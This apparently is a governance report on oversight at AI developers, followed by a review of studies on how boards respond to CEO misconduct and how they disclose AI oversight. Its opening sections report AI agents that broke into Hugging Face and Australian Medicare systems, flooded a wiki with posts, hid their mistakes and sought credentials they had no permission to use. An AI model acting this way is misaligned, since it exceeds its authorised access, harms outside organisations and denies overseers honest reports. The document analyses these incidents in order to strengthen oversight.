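In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

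On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, including some in which models had concealed mistakes or sought credentials they had no permission to use. By mid-October, Fortune had counted nineteen. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI announced for future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and one who wants it disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Fried and Sabin mention no appeal to the board, so the executives whom a disclosure would embarrass may make the final decision.

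OpenAI's policy on raising concerns leaves similar discretion. Under the January 2026 version (OpenAI, 2026), the compliance team reviews safety concerns and "may escalate" them to senior leadership, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company may also notify the board's audit committee of serious misconduct. The older policy (OpenAI, 2024) was a little firmer because it described a set process for sending some kinds of concern directly to the audit committee. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, welcomed the compliance team's larger role because it had worried about conflicts of interest in the legal team. The new policy does not mention the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may handle them separately.

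In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, how it had overseen the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, and the public record does not seem to show when anyone told the committee about Hugging Face or the wiki.

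The directors may have been informed despite that silence, since board committees rarely publish their minutes. Altman is a director, so at least one board member may have known early, but it is unclear whether the others did.

A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should examine management's decisions instead of the behavior of "rogue" agents. The argument also applies to directors. A director who hears that an agent went rogue may think of it as an accident, but she can learn about the people she supervises by asking who let it run without better controls. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that weak security controls were one cause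 of the incidents, along with models that had improved faster than the company expected.

### The Medicare portal

The best-dated example comes from Australia, whose government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
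| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The government caused some of the later delay by taking nine days to pass the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless criticised OpenAI's response.

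OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, which a board could have done little about that summer. The second came after someone had recorded the incident, so it reflects either a decision to wait or a failure to decide. Directors could have helped with that if they knew, but the public record does not show whether anyone told them in August. If the safety committee knew and accepted the delay, it shares the blame. Otherwise, news of an intrusion into a foreign government's system did not reach the board for a month.

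SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline probably would not have applied to the breach, which seems to have injured nobody. The law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most events that injure nobody.

### Three dismissed researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

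The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says a manager told him, but did not put in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI objected to her having access to an executive's email, though she had already asked the IT staff to remove that access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both accounts and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

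On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and top executives, and had understood that senior people supported it. They had also heard rumors about a "board-level memo" that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

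Unusually, the public knows who wrote to OpenAI's directors, when, and what they wrote, but the writers had already lost their jobs by then. If their account is accurate, some directors had been talking to safety staff before the dismissals, which is encouraging. Nobody has said whether the board approved the dismissals or heard about them in advance. The board had good reason to take an interest in them, because two of the three dismissed employees could have told it how the Hugging Face investigation had gone.

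### Anthropic's August report

In November METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much its models' progress had sped up. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the change to AI's help with research.

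Faster research leaves a company less time to test and secure each model, so directors need a good estimate of how fast research is moving. Any director who relied on the August report had an estimate that was too low. The public record does not show whether directors had seen other figures, or whether anyone inside Anthropic corrected the estimate for them before METR did. METR's finding does not establish that anybody meant to mislead the board, since an honest estimate of accelerating research can go out of date within weeks.

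The record is a little better for November. On November 10, Anthropic told investors in its amended registration statement that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Directors can be liable for falsehoods in a registration statement, so by then Anthropic's directors had a strong legal reason to ask about the threshold.

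The published assessment also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic withheld because it might help other developers speed up. That risk may justify keeping it from the public, but the directors should be able to read all of it.

### Getting information to directors without the chief executive

The simplest remedy is a rule that certain events must be reported to the board's safety committee within a few days, whether or not managers consider them serious. These would include an agent's intrusion into another organisation's system and the discovery that a published safety report was wrong. The events are hard to choose because directors who received every odd result would soon stop reading; OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs. But letting managers decide what is serious would restore the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.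 A short list of events that a junior engineer could recognise would probably work best.

Internal auditors, the employees who test a company's own controls, could check whether managers follow such a rule. Their head usually reports to the board's audit committee. At an AI developer, they could pick twenty incidents from the engineers' records and find out how many reached the directors, and how quickly. This takes little technical knowledge, but judging whether a safety test was any good takes a lot. Auditors who trained in accounting may only be able to confirm that somebody ran the test and filed the result.

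A chief safety officer would understand the tests better. The committee could protect the officer's direct access to directors by speaking with the officer alone at every meeting and keeping for itself the power to dismiss the officer or cut their pay. Chief executives may object that the officer could take every lost argument to the board, and a resentful chief executive could keep the officer out of important meetings. Direct access brings bad news to the board sooner, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that the board still has to find out whether it is true. Two senior executives went to the directors, but some of what they reported was second-hand and Sutskever had not checked it.

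Outside assessors can help with that, as METR did at Anthropic, but much depends on who hires them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, six days of access, according to Nolan. Blumenthal cites a New York Times report that the company dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. If the board's committee hired the assessors, managers could not set the limits alone. Korbak and his co-authors go further and want OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

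The usual objection to outside assessors is security, because each extra person with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. OpenAI says its dispute with the three researchers was about sensitive information. There are also few qualified assessors, and one that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. A committee could reduce the risk of leaks by checking assessors' security in advance. It could also offer multi-year contracts, so that assessors would not lose the work over a harsh report.

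Technical experts on the board would know which questions to ask and might notice that a test was missing from a report. OpenAI's safety committee has two: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano. But the field is small, so a board may have to choose between expertise and independence. The other directors may also leave safety entirely to the experts.

Staff can use protected channels to report problems that everyone senior has a reason to hide. SB 53's quarterly reports help, but a company can finish testing a model and release it within three months. Companies worry that such channels spread trade secrets, and OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. There is little reason to worry when staff report to a director, who is normally entitled to the company's information anyway. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, so someone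 who reports to the committee should sort them.

Employees will not use any reporting channel if they expect to lose their jobs for it. A board could require its safety committee to review the dismissal of anyone on the safety staff before it becomes final. Managers would reasonably object that this protects people who have mishandled secrets, and that an employee who expects to be fired could file a complaint to gain time. To address these objections, the company could suspend the person's access at once and give the committee a week to decide. At OpenAI, such a review would have let the directors ask Korbak, before the company dismissed him, what he had told METR.

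## Statistical studies and surveys of boards

Researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of accusations against chief executives and compared what followed, to find out how boards usually respond. Most of the accused ran ordinary listed companies, and none of the studies focuses on executives who misled their directors about a product's safety.

### How often accused chief executives leave

Larcker and Tayan, in *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, studied chief executives whose behavior was questionable but not clearly illegal. They searched news stories from 2000 to 2015 for the words "CEO" or "chairman" near any of 72 terms, such as "lying", "harass" and "tyrannical", and kept the 38 incidents that produced more than ten stories. At least 55% of the boards started an independent review. Boards dismissed 22 of the accused (58%).

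About a third of the incidents involved a chief executive who lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as a criminal record or a degree. This category is the closest to the lack of candor that OpenAI's directors alleged, though a false degree is much easier to prove than a misleading account of a safety review. Some boards dismissed a chief executive for a false résumé and others did not. Questionable uses of company money nearly always led to dismissal, but there were only about six of those cases.

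A newer study, *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements* (2025), compares personal with financial misconduct. Its sample has 59 personal cases and 324 financial ones, according to Greenhalgh (2025) in *Research*. About half of the chief executives in financial scandals kept their jobs. Michael Nalick, one of the researchers, writes in the University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows* (2025) that chief executives left five times as often after personal scandals. That cannot be literally true if about half left after financial scandals, because five times that rate would exceed 100%.

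The University of Florida headline *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* makes more sense, because it implies that about 10% of chief executives kept their jobs after a personal scandal. The figure of five may instead refer to the odds of leaving, in which case about 17% kept their jobs. Either way, the great majority lost them.

Aaron Hill, who led the study, told the University of Florida that after a financial fraud a chief executive can say "Hey, it wasn't me". This may also explain why Larcker and Tayan's few financial cases ended so differently, since they concerned the chief executive's own use of company money, which is hard to blame on accounting staff. A chief executive who gave the board a false safety report could often blame somebody else, as Marsh, the imaginary chief executive, could blame the chair of her safety panel.

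Walkling, Cline and Yore (2017), in *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions*, collected 219 personal indiscretions by executives, including some below the chief executive, and 106 related observations. Their cases include Scott Thompson of Yahoo, accused in 2012 of lying about a computer science degree, and Chris Albrecht of HBO, accused in 2007 of assaulting his girlfriend. They excluded misconduct in the business itself to measure how much an executive's personal integrity matters.

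Researchers found that an indiscretion raised the probability of a chief executive's departure by 41%. If 15% of chief executives leave in a normal year, about 21% would leave after an indiscretion. Chief executives who stayed after an indiscretion earned around $400,000 less in salary and bonus on average, and their directors lost a small percentage of shareholders' votes.

Most of the accused executives kept their jobs. In *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions*, Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018) infer that boards thought they were worth more than the damage they had caused. That seems too generous to the boards. The same researchers report in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions* that indiscretions are more common at poorly governed companies, where boards are less likely to discipline anyone. Some of those directors may never have weighed the executive's value.

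The share of accused executives who left ranges from under half to about 90% across the three studies. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Larcker and Tayan included only cases with heavy news coverage, which puts pressure on a board, while Walkling and colleagues included executives few people had heard of. Researchers also have to decide which departures were dismissals, because companies usually announce a resignation or retirement. Larcker and Tayan counted a departure as a dismissal if it coincided with the first reports or followed public pressure on the board. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia would probably count as a dismissal under that rule.

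*Political ideology of the board and CEO dismissal following financial misconduct* (2019) finds that politically conservative boards dismissed chief executives more often than liberal boards did at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. *Organizational Identity Orientation and CEO Dismissal After Corporate Misconduct* (2026) links dismissals at S&P 500 companies between 2004 and 2017 to how each company described its relationships in letters to shareholders. Both findings are correlations, but they are a reason not to treat a dismissal as a measure of how badly the executive behaved.

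### How long boards take

The boards that Larcker and Tayan studied took an average of 375 days to dismiss a chief executive, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CEO scandals can hurt organizations' reputations for years*. This average is misleading because one board took nine years, which accounts for about two-fifths of the total. The median is zero days, since 11 of the 22 chief executives left on the day the story broke and at least one left earlier.

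The researchers also started counting at the first news story, not when the board heard the allegation. HP's directors spent six weeks on the accusation against Mark Hurd, but the public learned of it only when he left, so his case would count as zero. A director can therefore learn very little from these figures about how long a careful investigation takes.

Nalick sensibly advises boards to slow down and gather the facts, but his study compared kinds of scandal, so it does not show that slower boards make better decisions.

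### Founders and high performers

Nalick writes that strong results tend not to protect a chief executive after a personal scandal, and gives Hurd as an example, since many people credited him with turning HP around. Greenhalgh describes the same study slightly differently, writing that company performance had some influence on what boards did.

There is much less evidence on founders. Two of the chief executives in Larcker and Tayan's sample returned to the companies that had dismissed them. One had founded First Marblehead, which dismissed him for giving expensive gifts to a client's employees and rehired him three years later to improve its performance. The other was a large shareholder of Restoration Hardware, which dismissed him over a relationship with an employee and brought him back after a year.

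Sam Altman and Huang are founders too, and both returned within two weeks. Founders and large owners probably find it easier to come back, because they often have votes, loyal employees or knowledge that a successor lacks. But four cases are too few to establish this, particularly when people remember them because the chief executive returned. A proper test would compare founders with hired managers who faced similar accusations.

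### Dismissals for ethical lapses

Researchers can also study misconduct by looking at why chief executives leave. PwC's *CEO turnover at record high; successors following long serving CEOs struggling* (2019) covers the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. In 2018, 39% of the chief executives whom boards forced out left over ethical lapses, up from 26% in 2017. For the first time, more were forced out for ethical lapses than for poor financial performance. The figure for ethical lapses in 2008 was 10%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *PwC*.

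The widely reported 39% represents about 35 people, since The Washington Post's *More CEOs forced out for ethical lapses than poor financial performance* (2019) gives the total number of forced departures as 89. PwC also defines ethical lapses broadly. It includes chief executives who lost their jobs over other employees' misconduct, and it counts environmental disasters as well as fraud and affairs.

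PwC's *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past* reports that dismissals for ethical lapses rose from 3.9% of all CEO departures in 2007–11 to 5.3% in 2012–16, an increase of about a third. Over the same period, other forced departures fell from 27.2% to 15%. Ethical lapses therefore doubled as a share of forced departures, from 13% to 26%, largely because boards were dismissing fewer chief executives for other reasons.

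exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) gives a much lower figure. exechange, a research firm, examined 2,705 departures between 2017 and 2025 from companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market. Only 44, or 1.6%, came amid misconduct allegations. The firm judged that boards had forced out about a third of all those who left, so misconduct was openly involved in roughly 5% of forced departures.

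The two firms studied different companies and years, and exechange uses its own scoring formula to decide who was forced out. The formula adds points for signs such as short notice or a missing explanation. Each percentage mostly reflects the definitions behind it, so neither gives boards a reliable normal rate of misconduct.

### What share prices can show

To estimate what a scandal costs shareholders, researchers use an event study. They measure the return on a share when the news breaks and subtract the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

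$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's actual return and $R_m$ is the market's. Researchers estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from how the share moved before the news.

Suppose Marsh's company is publicly traded, and its shares usually rise or fall by 1.5% when the market rises or falls by 1%. On the day a newspaper accuses her of lying to the board, the market rises by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4%. Without the news, investors would have expected the shares to rise by 1.5% (taking $\alpha$ as zero), so the abnormal return is −5.5%. If the company was worth $200 billion before the news, its shareholders' abnormal loss was about $11 billion.

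Larcker and Tayan used a simpler version that subtracts the market's return from the company's. They found an average loss of 3.1% over the three days around the first story, but a median loss of 1.1%. The shares of 11 of the 38 companies did better than the market. Walkling and colleagues found an average loss of 1.6% for all executives and 4.1%, or $226 million, when the accused was the chief executive.

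These averages are more reliable than any single case. Suppose a share typically moves by about 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over three days, these movements would add up to about 3.5%, so a 3% fall at one company could easily be chance. If 38 cases are independent, the typical error in their average is about 0.6%.

An event study measures how much news surprises investors. Drexel University's *Sex, Lies and Indiscretions by Executives Can Cost Their Firms Millions* (2018) reports that share prices reacted less in industries with a reputation for breaking federal rules, where investors expected less of managers. A small fall may therefore mean either that the misconduct was minor or that investors were not surprised. Larcker and Tayan found an average loss of only 0.8% when boards dismissed the executive, because many investors had already expected the dismissal.

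Longer-term effects are harder to measure. *Scandals not bad for business in the long term, study finds* (2015) reports that Jory and colleagues examined scandals linked to chief executives between 1993 and 2011 and found a sudden initial fall in share prices but no lasting harm. Nalick points out that HP's shares fell by more than 40% within a year of Hurd's departure, but other events that year, including the new chief executive's plans, may also have contributed.

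A rise in the share price doesn't prove that a board was right to take a chief executive back, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose investors think Marsh's company is worth $200 billion with her and $180 billion without her. After the board dismisses her, they give her an even chance of returning, so the company trades at $190 billion. When the board reinstates her, the company's value rises by about 5%. The rise would be the same whether the directors had read every relevant email or none, because investors have learned only that she is back. They might even believe that she lied and still expect to make more money with her in charge.

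A share price also does not reflect harm to people who own no shares. A developer that hides a dangerous flaw in its model may be worth more until somebody discovers the flaw. Investors often react to several things at once, as they did at Nvidia in November 2026.

### The missing cases

All the misconduct studies have a selection problem because the cases researchers can see differ from those they cannot. A case enters the data only if somebody makes an allegation, the allegation becomes public and, in Larcker and Tayan's study, it attracts more than ten news stories. Researchers never see complaints that the head of human resources suppressed or that a board settled with a confidential payment. They also miss most executives whom an investigation quietly cleared.

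Studies that rely on news reports can greatly misjudge how often boards dismiss accused chief executives. Suppose 100 boards each receive a serious allegation against their chief executive. Thirty cases become public, and boards dismiss 18 of those chief executives. The other 70 cases stay secret, and boards dismiss 14 of those chief executives. A researcher who relies on the news will conclude that boards dismiss 60% of accused chief executives, when the true figure is 32%. News reports could also understate the rate if boards quietly remove the worst offenders before reporters notice.

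There is good evidence that companies hide cases. In exechange's data, 30.8% of announcements gave no reason for the departure. Stryker, a medical device company, said its chief executive had left "for family reasons", and his affair with a former employee became public only later. Larcker and Tayan acknowledge that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

The price studies have the same weakness, since newspapers are more likely to cover scandals that matter to investors. This weakness also makes it hard to tell whether personal misconduct predicts other wrongdoing. Larcker and Tayan report that 45% of the companies they studied later had a significant unrelated governance problem, such as a lawsuit or an accounting correction, but they give no figure for similar companies without a scandal. Reporters may also look harder at a company that has already had a scandal.

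The data include few private companies. A study of listed companies, for example, would have left out OpenAI in 2023. Allegations that a chief executive misled directors about the business may be especially rare in the data, because the directors are often the only people who know what they were told.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give several hundred directors the same file on a chief executive accused of misleading the board, tell half that she founded the company and half that she joined two years ago, and compare their decisions. They could vary the company's results in the same way. No one appears to have published such an experiment with real directors. The findings would still need to be interpreted cautiously, because directors reading about an imaginary company do not face real pressures such as 700 employees threatening to resign.

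### How many boards oversee AI

The data on AI oversight come mainly from listed companies' disclosures, especially the proxy statements they send shareholders before annual meetings. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) has the largest sample. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) covers the S&P 100, some of the largest US companies. Niemann's *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (2025) and Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025) both describe the accounting firm EY's review of Fortune 100 filings. Henderson and Smith's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) gives more recent figures for the S&P 500.

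| Source | Companies | Board oversight | At least one director with AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 8% disclose board oversight of AI | 16% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% disclose it, about 34% through a committee | Not counted |
| Niemann and Morrison | 80 of the Fortune 100, filings to July 2025 | 40% assign AI to a committee | 35% |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | 17% have a technology committee | 37% |

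Large companies disclose much more about board oversight of AI than small ones, and disclosure has risen quickly. Only 11% of the Fortune 100 companies EY studied had assigned AI oversight to a board committee in 2024. Companies usually assign it to the audit committee, which already oversees the accounts and often cybersecurity.

ISS concludes that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to govern it. That may be true, but its figures cannot establish it because they measure disclosure. EY pointed out in an earlier count of cybersecurity practices that a company may do something without mentioning it in its filings. A company may also report oversight that it doesn't carry out, since adding a sentence about AI to a committee's duties takes almost no effort.

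"AI expertise" is also a loose term. ISS-Corporate's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* counted anyone who had sat on the board of a company in AI or a relevant industry. Such a person might know a lot about selling software but nothing about testing a model for deception. Even under broad definitions, few directors qualify. Henderson and Smith put the share of S&P 500 directors with AI experience at 5%, and The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts the share with AI expertise below 3%. Meanwhile, 83% of S&P 500 companies now list AI as a risk.

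In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of listed US companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% said specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI, was very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said fitting in with the board's culture was. In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025), nearly eight in ten directors at technology, media and telecoms companies said their board spent too little time on AI.

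The nearest figure on regular reporting comes from *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in late 2025. But a board could discuss AI at every meeting without seeing an incident report. The survey also found that 63% of organisations with high returns on AI discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Protiviti suggests that board attention explains the gap, but a company that earns a lot from AI also has more reason to discuss it.

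Nearly all of these companies use AI that someone else developed. Their boards worry about leaked customer data, wasted investment and employees who trust a chatbot too much. The board of a frontier developer has to consider whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or whether the company's own AI agents are breaking into other people's computers. A bank's experience with the risks of using AI is therefore of limited use to a frontier developer's board.

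Of the six developers whose governing documents were compared earlier, only Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had listed shares in 2025, so the counts for that year include at most those three. Meta assigns AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, so the counts group it with companies such as a retailer whose audit committee reviews a customer-service chatbot. Wenger found that Meta's proxy statement did not describe its directors' skills or any continuing education for them. The weapons and aircraft maker Lockheed Martin disclosed considerably more about its oversight of AI.

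The six developers are too few to show whether safety committees work, though it would be easy to count how many have one. The companies also differ in who controls them, what they build and how much they publish. If OpenAI reported more incidents than Meta, the reason might be weaker oversight, more agents or a greater willingness to admit mistakes.
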